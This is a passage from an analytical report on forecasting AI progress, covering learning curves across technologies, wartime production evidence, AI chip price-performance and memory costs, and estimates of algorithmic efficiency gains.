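
| Technology | Central forecast of the ten-year fall in cost | Range with two chances in three |
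|---|---|---|
| Wind turbines | 1.5-fold | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Solar panels | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.6 |
| DRAM memory chips | 90-fold | 9 to 860 |
| Transistors | 150-fold | 36 to 620 |

The ranges for computing hardware are very wide, but even their low ends are large improvements. A forecaster could therefore be very confident that transistors would get much cheaper, but could not predict the fall in price even to within a factor of ten. More elaborate methods have not clearly done better. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 studies of trend extrapolation and notes that the field still has no generally accepted best method.

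### Solar panels

Solar panels are the best-known success of this kind of forecasting. According to Farmer and Lafond, a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 it cost $0.82, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. From 1980 to 2013 the price fell by about 10% a year.

Solar panel prices rose for several years in the 2000s, partly because materials became more expensive. Nagy and colleagues, whose solar data ended in 2009, nevertheless forecast that the long decline would resume, and it did. Forecasters who used detailed models of the energy system did much worse. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, collected 2,905 model projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but costs fell by about 15% a year.

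Farmer and Lafond expected solar panel prices to keep falling by 10% a year after 2013, and gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their central forecast for 2024 works out at about $0.27 per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range of roughly $0.06 to $1.25. In 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for about $0.10 per watt, or about $0.075 in 2013 dollars, which is within the range but only a little over a quarter of the central forecast.

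Wright's law would have been off by about as much. World solar capacity grew roughly 16-fold, or four doublings, between 2013 and 2024. At a learning rate of 23%, that would have lowered the price only to about $0.29. Part of the gap between the predicted and actual price may not last, because the industry had built too many factories and many manufacturers were selling at a loss. Lafond and colleagues also used selling prices for solar, and they caution that prices and costs do not always change at the same rate.

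### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Coal is the clearest counterexample. Its price has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend, and Farmer and Lafond note that after inflation it costs about what it did in 1890. Engineers made coal-fired power stations much cheaper to build during the twentieth century, but the stations still have to burn fuel, and the cost of that fuel limits how far the price of electricity can fall. Solar power has a milder version of the same problem, because the cost of mounting, wiring and installing panels has fallen more slowly than the cost of the panels.

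The cost of electricity from American nuclear reactors rose by a factor of two or three over the period that Farmer and Lafond examined, and for decades expert forecasts of that cost were too low by a factor of about three. The National Academies list French reactors and the Lockheed TriStar airliner as further cases of "negative learning", in which costs rose as manufacturers gained experience. Part of the increase for nuclear power paid for safety, so a 1980s reactor was a different product from a 1960s one, even though both produced electricity.

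Failures like these are probably more common in the world than in the data. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement, among them crude oil, gasoline, corn and nuclear electricity. That is reasonable for studying how improving technologies behave, but a forecaster in 1960 would not have known which products would improve. The original 66 were already a favourable selection, because the data come mostly from published studies of experience curves, and researchers seldom publish a curve for a product that never got cheaper. Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 book in which the Boston Consulting Group argued for the experience curve, so they end before the 1973 oil crisis.

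Learning rates vary a great deal even among the technologies that did improve. The median exponent in Lafond and colleagues' table is about 0.6, a learning rate of 34%, and roughly half of the 51 technologies fall between solar panels at 23% and transistors at 44%. The median is probably too high because the exponents of slow-growing products are inflated. Ten doublings of production cut the cost about 14-fold at the solar rate and about 360-fold at the transistor rate. Knowing that a new technology will follow a learning curve is therefore not much help unless its own data show how steep the curve is. Many forecasters use the traditional figure of 20% as a default, but Lafond and colleagues think it almost certainly results from which cases people studied first.

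### Why the slope does not reveal the cause

All of these forecasts could be accurate even if production had no effect on cost. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned modellers against reading the slope of a learning curve as the effect of experience. Costs fall for many reasons, and lower costs raise sales, so a plot of cost against cumulative production mixes the effect of experience on cost with the effect of cost on sales.

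A small example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose an industry's costs fall by 5% a year while its production grows by 10% a year. The slope of its learning curve is then 5/10, so b appears to be 0.5 and the learning rate appears to be 29%. Suppose also that every 1% cut in price raises sales by 1%, and that demand grows by another 5% a year for unrelated reasons such as rising incomes. Three quite different industries would produce exactly these figures:

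| True learning exponent b | Yearly fall in cost from time alone | Yearly fall in cost if the unrelated demand growth doubles to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 6.25% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

In the top row, experience has no effect on costs. Costs fall by 5% a year because of outside advances, this adds 5% to sales growth, and an analyst who plots the results finds a perfect learning curve. In the bottom row, experience does cause the fall in costs, but the historical data are identical. Government subsidies for demand would double the pace of progress in the bottom-row industry and have no effect on it in the top-row industry. Likewise, if spending stopped growing, progress would slow only in the industry where it depends on experience.

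More data would help only if it came from a case where something other than price drove demand and where production did not grow at a steady exponential rate.

### Evidence from the Second World War

American arms production between 1940 and 1945 comes close to meeting both conditions. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used it as a natural experiment in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020). US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the army ordered what the fighting required. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Orders then levelled off and fell as the course of the war changed, so cumulative production, current production and time no longer moved together.

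Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September. By the following spring output had dropped sharply, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. This is evidence against economies of scale as the main explanation for the fall in labour. Experience and time both kept increasing, so this case alone can't separate their effects.

To separate them, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer pooled data on many products and estimated how much of each month's fall in cost was associated with growth in cumulative production and how much happened regardless. They used three datasets: monthly labour hours for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles; early and late unit costs for 523 military products; and indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department.

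| Data | Learning exponent b | Learning rate | Fall per month from time alone | Share of the cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 0.22 | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.055 | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.11 | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and time contributed about equally. Ignoring time would have overstated the effect of experience, as Nordhaus warned, raising its estimated exponent in the unit-cost data from 0.055 to 0.098.

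The labour data give the firmest result. In the contract prices, the effect of experience is not statistically significant once time is included, and it disappears if each branch has its own time trend. The figures for manufacturers' prewar production are also estimates. With other plausible estimates, time's share is often larger, though not above about 70%.

Some studies of single factories attribute less of the improvement in productivity to experience. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant stopped rising when production was cut back, and Peter Thompson found that much of the productivity gain credited to learning in the Liberty ship yards came from extra machinery. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that the B-17 result does not hold across their larger collection of products. But they cannot measure machinery or research for each product, so the effect they attribute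 to experience may include the effects of both.

In the labour data, time alone cut costs by about 23% a year, far faster than in peacetime industry, so something about those years must have reduced labour hours across all the factories at once. Likely causes include new plants and equipment, and federal research spending, which grew very fast. Perhaps half of the fall in cost did not depend on how many units of a particular product the factories made, but much of that half may have depended on government spending elsewhere rather than on the passage of time.

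### Progress from research

Some technologies improve substantially in cost or performance before commercial production begins. *Rapid Improvements with No Commercial Production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) examines 13 of them. The gains came from research in which scientists created better materials, changed the manufacturing process or made the features of a device smaller. Wright's law can't explain these gains because it ties improvement to cumulative production, which was still zero.

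Research may also be how production lowers costs. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a study of a large chemical company by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, which found the closest link between production and cost in products whose manufacturing process the company had researched. A company has more reason to pay for such research when a product sells in large volumes, because saving one cent per unit is then worth more. On this account, a learning curve partly reflects how a growing market attracts research money. Solar panels in Japan fit this pattern, since according to the National Academies their cost barely changed during the years of basic research and fell rapidly once serious funding went into applied research.

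*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examines how much research each improvement in a technology takes. Its best-known case is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but each doubling took 18 times as many researchers at the end of that period as at the start. Research productivity therefore fell by almost 7% a year, halving about once a decade. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

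The growth of transistor counts is the standard evidence that steady exponential progress requires growing research effort, but it is less discouraging for AI than it first appears. Transistor counts grew by about 35% a year in logarithmic terms, while research effort grew by a little under 7%, so each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of transistors per chip. In the research model described earlier, that is a return to research r of about 5, far above 1, the threshold at which progress could sustain itself if its products did the research.

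The figure of 5 is probably too high, because it includes gains that chipmakers got from larger factories, more expensive equipment and growing sales rather than from research. The 18-fold increase is also open to dispute. Chip companies' research budgets also pay for work unrelated to packing in more transistors, such as designing new products, and transistor counts don't measure improvements in power use and reliability. Some of the decline in productivity may come from more teams working on the same problem at the same time, rather than from the remaining problems being harder.

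A more basic objection is to how Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity, which they count as constant if the same number of researchers produces the same percentage growth every year. Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2023) that productivity in whole economies has grown by roughly equal amounts, not equal percentages. If so, constant research effort should not be expected to produce constant percentage growth. This objection is serious for national economies but weak for chips, where growth was exponential for half a century.

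### What carries over to AI

Chips are the easy part of the comparison with other technologies, because a floating-point operation is a fairly standard product, like a kilowatt-hour. Its cost means much the same thing from one year to the next.

Learning curves are harder to apply to AI capability. The training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability resembles a unit cost, as long as the test measures the same thing each time. But a frontier training run is more like building the world's fastest airplane each year than making another copy of Wright's airplane, and there is no reason to expect the cost of building each year's fastest airplane to fall.

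The older data are weakest on improvements in product quality. Farmer and Lafond could not adjust for the improving quality of products such as television sets. The wartime study covered factories that mostly made fixed designs, and it gives this as a reason for caution in applying its results to industries that keep changing the product. It also cites a study of Indian companies in which unit costs in research-intensive industries tended to rise with experience, apparently because the companies put their research into better products instead of cheaper ones. AI developers have also chosen to put their research into better products. The evidence from learning curves therefore bears on what it would cost to reproduce today's capabilities in ten years, and only indirectly on the cost of developing more advanced ones.

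It is also unclear what cumulative production would mean for algorithms, since running a finished model a billion times does not obviously help anyone train the next one with less compute. Cumulative research effort is a better counterpart, so the work of Bloom and colleagues is more relevant to algorithms than Wright's work on airplanes.

With those reservations, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough idea of how far off a ten-year forecast for AI could be. This example assumes that chips improve 1.49-fold a year and algorithms threefold. If volatility rises with the rate of improvement as it did in their data, K is about 0.32 for chips and 0.86 for algorithms. With ten years of data, the typical forecast error after another ten years is then a factor of about 7 for chips and 160 for algorithms. If the two are independent, the typical error for their product is a factor of about 230.

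Over the same ten years, the two trends together would multiply efficiency about three million times. Because returns are logarithmic, a 230-fold error in efficiency becomes a much smaller error in capability. On a flat budget, at the slope implied by today's growth rates, chips and algorithms would add about 76 points to the ECI in ten years, with a two-in-three chance of a gain between roughly 50 and 100. Capability would almost certainly keep rising, but keeping today's pace would take 140 points, which has only a one or two in a hundred chance under the formula. If algorithms are improving tenfold a year, the chance is closer to one in eight, although no technology in the data has improved nearly that fast.

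Even these odds assume that the trends in chips and algorithms would continue under a flat budget. That assumption can't be tested with the formula, which is based on industries whose output almost always kept growing. Nagy and colleagues note that production rarely fell much for any of their 62 technologies. If growing production and research budgets caused even half of the past decline in costs, as the wartime data suggest, the central forecast of 76 points is too high.

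## How fast AI chips get cheaper

The ten-year forecast for AI assumed that chips would keep improving 1.49-fold a year. That figure is based on three years of data and one change of chip generation. To judge whether this rate can last, we need to know which improvements engineers can repeat, and whether falling prices reflect falling costs.

### The recent pace and the longer record

Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by adding up the computing performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and dividing it by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew 49% a year, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, when buyers began switching to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the company that designs most AI chips. After that, it grew roughly 100% a year.

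The data include only one generational jump, so the result depends heavily on the method. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives a gain in performance per dollar of 40% a year, but a longer comparison supports the higher figure of about 49%. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 from 2016, which is also about 49% a year.

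The most thorough long-run study is *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). It covers 102 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work.

| Measure | Period | Yearly gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 49% |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 2007–2025 | 41% |
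| The same GPUs, 32-bit arithmetic | 2007–2025 | 31% |
| Moore's law, at one doubling every two years | – | 41% |
| Transistor prices in Farmer and Lafond's data | – | 65% |

Del Sozzo and colleagues don't adjust prices for inflation. Epoch AI's figure is 45% without that adjustment, so the recent pace is only slightly above the long-run one. AI chips have kept up with the familiar version of Moore's law, but transistor prices fell considerably faster during their best decades.

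### Where the gains come from

For half a century, chips improved mainly because engineers could make transistors smaller with every generation. Shrinking them now yields less. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) compares Nvidia's A100 with the H100, released roughly three years later. Transistor density rose by 50%, whereas doubling every two years would have raised it by 180%. The price per transistor went up, although that price includes Nvidia's profit.

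Nvidia also made its chips larger, until they approached the maximum area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Blackwell gets around this limit by joining two pieces of silicon, called dies. Designers can keep adding dies, but two dies need twice as much silicon, so this raises performance per chip more than performance per dollar.

Specialised circuits brought a much bigger jump. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and Tensor Cores, which multiply small grids of numbers in one operation, in 2017. Neural networks consist mostly of such multiplications. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the two changes together raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. Nvidia is still making more room for these circuits by removing others. The newest Blackwell chips, for example, have little hardware for the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific simulations. But designers can specialise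 a chip for the same work only once. Spread over 18 years, a tenfold gain equals 14% a year. Without it, the long-run rate of 41% would have been about 24%.

Lowering precision is the clearest example of a gain that eventually runs out. Halving the number of bits a chip uses to store each number roughly doubles its speed.

| Bits per number | Different values it can represent | Relative speed | Speed × bits |
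|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 256 | 2 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 16 |

Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers quadruples the speed, which would otherwise take about three and a half years at 49% a year. The number of bits can be halved only twice more, from 4 to 2 and then 1, and each halving reduces accuracy.

Epoch AI measures performance as speed times bits, the last column of the table, so its 49% excludes this gain. A developer that moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training over those three years without harming its models would have seen an 88% improvement a year. The extra speed-up would have ended once the switch was complete.

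Claims about chip progress often include these one-time gains. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, refers to a thousandfold increase in performance per chip between 2016 and 2024. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, that figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on the older chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the newer one, and also counts a feature that doubles speed when half the numbers are zero in a suitable pattern. Without these two factors, the increase is about 130-fold, or 84% a year instead of 138%.

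Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch them, grew 23% a year, while 16-bit performance grew 62%. Bandwidth per dollar rose by only 8% a year. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory chips stacked next to the processor, more than doubled the bandwidth of Nvidia's best data-centre chips when it arrived in 2016. Bandwidth has grown more steadily since then. Lower precision also helps, because each fetch brings in more numbers.

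Better packaging shortens the distance between processor and memory, and better networking lets thousands of chips exchange results with less waiting. Both increase the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run can use. This share can't exceed 100%, so a run that uses 40% of the peak could become at most 2.5 times faster this way. The rates in the first table describe peak speed, so they exclude both these gains and the time chips spend waiting for memory.

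If the one-time gains ended and chips improved by 24% a year, capability would rise by 6.7 ECI points a year instead of 7.6, assuming a flat budget and algorithms that improve threefold a year. The loss is fairly small because algorithms contribute much more than chips in this calculation.

### Counting chips or counting transistors

The best-known estimate of learning in semiconductors is for DRAM, the working memory of computers. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) covers 32 companies and seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. It finds an average learning rate of 20%, with most generations between 10% and 27%. Much of the learning consists of raising the yield, the share of chips that work. As many as 90% of chips can be defective early in a generation, and with experience the defective share can fall below 10%.

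The companies did not publish their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares. Using prices alone would be risky because the first company to sell a new generation can charge a large markup, which shrinks as competitors arrive. Their average learning rate is fairly robust, but the rates for single generations changed substantially when they allowed costs to vary with time as well as experience. The rate for one-megabit chips dropped from 18% to 1%, while the rate for four-megabit chips rose from 19% to 32%. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of the same industry, reports lower learning rates when the analysis accounts for companies making several products at once.

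Lafond and colleagues' learning rate for DRAM was 38%, nearly twice as high, largely because they counted bits rather than chips. Each DRAM generation held four times as many bits per chip as the last. Suppose a new chip costs as much as its predecessor did at the same stage, and manufacturers sell twice as many. The cost per chip then follows a new 20% curve in each generation. But output measured in bits grows eightfold per generation while the cost per bit falls fourfold, so the exponent b is ln 4 / ln 8, or two thirds, which is a learning rate of 37%.

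Most of the fall in the cost of memory and transistors therefore came from designing denser chips rather than from practice at making a particular one. Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation appreciably reduced the cost of the next in only two of seven cases. A company that kept making the same chip would soon get most of the savings that practice could bring, and would then have to pay for a new generation to make further progress.

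### Fitting a curve to AI chips

Whether the learning curve for AI chips rises or falls depends on the unit. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, after inflation, so the price per chip has risen with experience, but the price per unit of computing has fallen 37-fold.

Epoch AI's quarterly figures are enough for a rough estimate of the learning rate. Between the last quarters of 2023 and 2025, performance per dollar rose 2.6-fold, while the total computing power sold since the start of 2023 grew about 17-fold. This implies b = 0.34, or a learning rate of 21%. But the rate is 8% for the period up to the third quarter of 2024 and 30% for the period after it. The overall rate is close to Irwin and Klenow's 20% only by coincidence, because theirs is based on the number of chips rather than computing power.

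Prices within a single generation of chips have fallen slowly. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, cumulative sales of the H100 and the closely related H200 grew almost fivefold, and their price fell by 18% after inflation. This is a fall of about 8% for each doubling of cumulative sales, based on Epoch AI's approximate yearly prices.

A chip's price is a poor guide to its manufacturing cost when the seller's margin is large. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a margin of about 80% on this Blackwell chip, which implies a price of about $32,000. Memory accounts for $2,900 of the manufacturing cost and packaging for $1,100, while the processor dies, which do the computing, account for less than 15%.

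These figures imply that the kind of learning Irwin and Klenow studied could lower the price only slightly. Epoch AI assumes that a silicon wafer costs $17,000 and that about 60% of the dies on it work. Roughly 65 dies of this size fit on a wafer, so a working die costs about $440, and a B200 needs two. Raising the yield to 90% would save about $300 per chip, or 1% of the price. Packaging failures are more expensive because they also destroy the memory. If one package in five fails, the wasted parts add about $900 to the cost of each good one.

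The learning curve for AI chips also depends on whose experience is counted. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, also makes chips for phones and computers, and the memory suppliers serve many other industries. Irwin and Klenow found that companies learned from each other's output, even across borders. If AI chips benefit from the experience of the whole semiconductor industry, progress would slow less when AI spending levelled off. But AI companies now buy so much memory and advanced packaging that a pause in their spending would affect the wider industry too.

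With so few generations, a learning curve for AI chips is little more than a restatement of the price trend.

### The memory shortage and other rising costs

Smaller transistors used to save power as well as money. Until the mid-2000s, shrinking a transistor cut its power use roughly in proportion to its area, so engineers could put more transistors on a chip and run them faster without producing more heat per square millimetre. That relationship, known as Dennard scaling, no longer holds. Nvidia's best data-centre chip was rated at 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025. Chips still do more calculations per watt every year, but efficiency has not improved fast enough to stop the power use of each chip from rising.

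Chip factories have become expensive. Valyu, a vendor whose figures deserve some caution, puts the price of a leading-edge memory plant at $14 billion to $36 billion. A $20 billion plant with a useful life of five years has to earn $4 billion a year just to recover the cost of building it. Manufacturers can spread that cost over many chips while demand is growing, but this would be harder if demand were flat.

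In 2026, demand for memory grew faster than supply. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports estimates by the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%. The average price must therefore have risen about 4.5-fold. At the pace of improvement in Farmer and Lafond's data, that increase reversed more than three years of progress, even though manufacturers had more experience than ever.

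AI caused much of the shortage, because memory manufacturers have favoured HBM over ordinary DRAM. According to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, new plants planned by SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier, are unlikely to ease it before late 2027. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* adds that manufacturers are wary of building too much, because prices could collapse if demand falls. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) describes AI companies and cloud providers signing three- to five-year contracts to secure supplies and control costs.

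*Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility of overcapacity later. Prices might then fall very quickly, and a forecaster who looked only at those years would mistake the end of a shortage for rapid technical progress.

Memory was already becoming a larger part of the cost of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't include the price increases of 2026.

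### Price, manufacturing cost and the cost of ownership

If the memory in a B200 doubled in price, the chip would cost about $2,900, or 45%, more to manufacture. Nvidia could pass on only that increase, which would raise the chip's price by 9%, or keep its 80% margin by raising the price 45%. It could also absorb the increase.

By late 2026 the shortage had barely affected Nvidia's profits. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the company's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October. This is lower than the margin on the B200 alone, partly because Nvidia also sells complete systems, which probably have lower margins. Nvidia expected a gross margin of 71% to 72% for the following quarter, so costs would take 28 or 29 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 25. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates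 $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have also led the company to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028.

Chip prices could also fall without any technical progress, because margins are large. If competition cut the margin on a B200 from 80% to 50%, its price would drop from $32,000 to $12,800. That drop equals 2.3 years of improvement at 49% a year, but it could happen only once. Google already avoids Nvidia's margin by designing its own chips, called TPUs, and paying manufacturing partners to make them. In Epoch AI's data, the TPU v6e provides about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. Much of that advantage may come from comparing what Google pays its suppliers for the TPU with what customers pay Nvidia for the GB300.

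A data-centre owner also pays for electricity, cooling and buildings. These costs depend more on how much power the chips use than on their price. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance per watt of each year's best Nvidia chips grew 55% a year, compared with about 38% for performance per dollar.

The total cost of owning a unit of computing can therefore fall faster than the cost of its chips. Suppose chips make up half the total, and power and buildings the other half. If the cost of a watt of data-centre capacity stays the same, the owner gets 46% more computing per dollar after a year. If scarce power makes each watt 20% more expensive, the gain drops to 33%, even with the same improvement in chips.

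## How fast algorithms improve, and how far the gains depend on scale

Algorithms usually add more than chips in the flat-budget calculations, but their rate of improvement is much harder to measure. Researchers can look up a chip's price and speed, but to estimate how much compute better methods save, they have to compare models that differ in size, data and design, and often guess how much compute went into each.

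### Two ways to estimate the rate

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a benchmark score, find each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and calculate how fast the compute requirement falls. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, did this at different score levels for models released between 2023 and 2025, using an average of ten benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At the median score level, the compute requirement fell 16-fold a year. An average across levels, weighted by Scher's own judgement, gave 57-fold a year.

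The results vary widely because each line runs through only a few models. At an index score of 45, six models released within seven months imply a 30,000-fold fall per year. At a score of 50, two models released five weeks apart imply a 2.1-fold fall per year. The estimates for the three levels with more than two years of data are probably the most reliable, and they range from 9- to 16-fold per year.

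The other way is to fit a scaling law with a time term to many models at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) starts from the Chinchilla law and lets better methods stretch a model's parameters and data:

L = E + A/N'^α + B/D'^β

N' = N · e^(ut)

D' = D · e^(vt)

Here N and D are the model's actual parameters and training tokens, t is the number of years since a base year, and N' and D' are the amounts that base-year methods would need for the same loss. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls at the rate u + v. For language models from 2012 to 2023, this rate was about 1.1 per year, which means the compute needed fell about threefold each year.

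Ho and colleagues fitted capability instead of loss, with k again as the slope of capability against the logarithm of compute. If capability at the frontier rises by g a year and the logarithm of training compute by f, the logarithm of the yearly algorithmic gain is

a = g/k - f

On their scale g is 0.55, and their figures imply an f of about 1.5. The estimated gain then depends heavily on k. The slope of the Llama 2 models, 0.20, implies a gain of about 4× a year, while the slope of the Llama 3.1 models, 0.12, implies about 20×. The average slope gives 6×. This estimate rose to 9× when Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

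The table gives the main estimates. The ranges come partly from a list that Anson Ho of Epoch AI published in February 2026.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 1× to 50× (95%, across model families) |
| Scher's overall guess (2025) | Mostly pretraining, for the coming year | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
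| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Anson Ho's guess (2026) | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The 2024 estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because its data end before the first reasoning models. The five estimates are also not fully independent, since Anson Ho led the work behind the first two and made the guess in the last, and Scher relied on Epoch AI's compute figures. All five are compatible with a rate of several times a year, but a developer on a flat budget would progress much faster at 50× a year than at 2×.

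### Why the estimates could be wrong

Leading companies seldom publish their training compute, so these datasets rely on open models and outside guesses, and one missing model can distort a trend. Scher thinks OpenAI's o1 was probably the first model to reach the level of xAI's Grok 3, perhaps with less compute. Without a good compute figure for o1, the trend at that level starts from Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute to train. This makes the trend look steeper than it should. Leaving Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model out of Scher's data lowers the weighted average from 57× to 44× but leaves the median at 16×.

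A different weakness of fitted formulas is that they usually assume every developer has equally good methods at any given date. But developers with the best methods tend to be among the biggest, so the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. This makes k too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. If some developers use extra compute to make up for poor methods, the error goes the other way. Parker Whitfill, who raised this problem, argued that the error could be very large. According to Epoch AI's Ho, the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the 2024 estimate.

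Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes progress look faster. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the training compute. Training both models takes 3% more compute than training the teacher alone, but the small model looks more than 30 times as efficient if the teacher's compute is ignored. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability but doesn't produce a more capable model, so it helps followers more than leaders. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. Scher aimed to measure how quickly followers catch up, so those estimates are probably too high for forecasting progress at the frontier.

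Newer models may also score well partly because their developers targeted popular benchmarks in training. Reasoning models reach a given score with less training compute but use more inference compute on every answer. Counting only training compute makes both effects look like gains in efficiency. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that early reasoning models brought a one-time gain of roughly a factor of ten on some tests.

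Estimates from inside AI companies may count some gains twice. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) suspects that Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× a year for algorithmic progress does this. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger cluster runs at 40% of its peak speed instead of the usual 60%. If engineers then restore the 60%, they have made the new chips as useful as the old ones. Counting their work as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain on top of the extra chips would overstate effective compute. Byrnes has no experience training language models and offers this only as a guess at what Amodei meant.

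### Training GPT-2 again

Repeating an old training run avoids some of these problems because the target stays fixed and the code is public. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 Google chips for a week, for about $43,000. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests in about three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for $73. The cost has therefore fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

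Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that, so 2.5× a year overstates algorithmic progress. Byrnes roughly divides the 600-fold fall into 6× from hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8× from better data. On this split, better learning algorithms and data together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 40, or about 1.7× a year.

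In a separate calculation cited by METR (2026), Parker Whitfill estimates that training to GPT-2's level has become 707 times as fast on the same hardware, again about 2.5-fold a year. This includes gains from lower-precision arithmetic and from FlashAttention, a program that reduces the time a chip spends waiting for memory. The number of calculations needed fell only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Hans Gundlach of MIT arrived at a similar rate, though he put the total cost saving at only about 75-fold.

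Recent progress in retraining GPT-2 has been faster. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants try to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. METR counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement, or more than sixfold a year. But techniques taken directly from existing papers and software contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0, and inventions made in the contest only 1.6, so much of the early improvement was catching up with published research.

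The contest also rewards tricks that work only on one small model. Some ideas do transfer to other models. For example, the Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 use Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters that was developed in the contest. But a contest at one size cannot show whether a method saves more compute on larger models, and such extra savings could explain the difference between 1.7× a year here and 10× in Ho's guess.

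Ho is suspicious of his own figure of 10× a year for a related reason. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods should be nearly a million times more efficient, but the two designs do not look that different. He suggests that some methods save far more compute at large scale, and that much of the progress comes from better data.

### A parallel shift or a steeper slope

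On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, a method that shifts the whole line to the left saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. A method that makes the line steeper saves a larger proportion as scale increases.

Suppose the old method gains 10 points from every tenfold increase in compute. Method A needs a tenth of the compute to reach the same score at every scale. Method B starts at the same score as the old method but gains 15 points from every tenfold increase. The "saving" columns show how many times as much compute the old method would need to match each method's score.

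| Training compute (FLOP) | Old method | Method A: parallel shift | Saving with A | Method B: steeper slope | Saving with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 100 | 110 | 10× | 100 | none |
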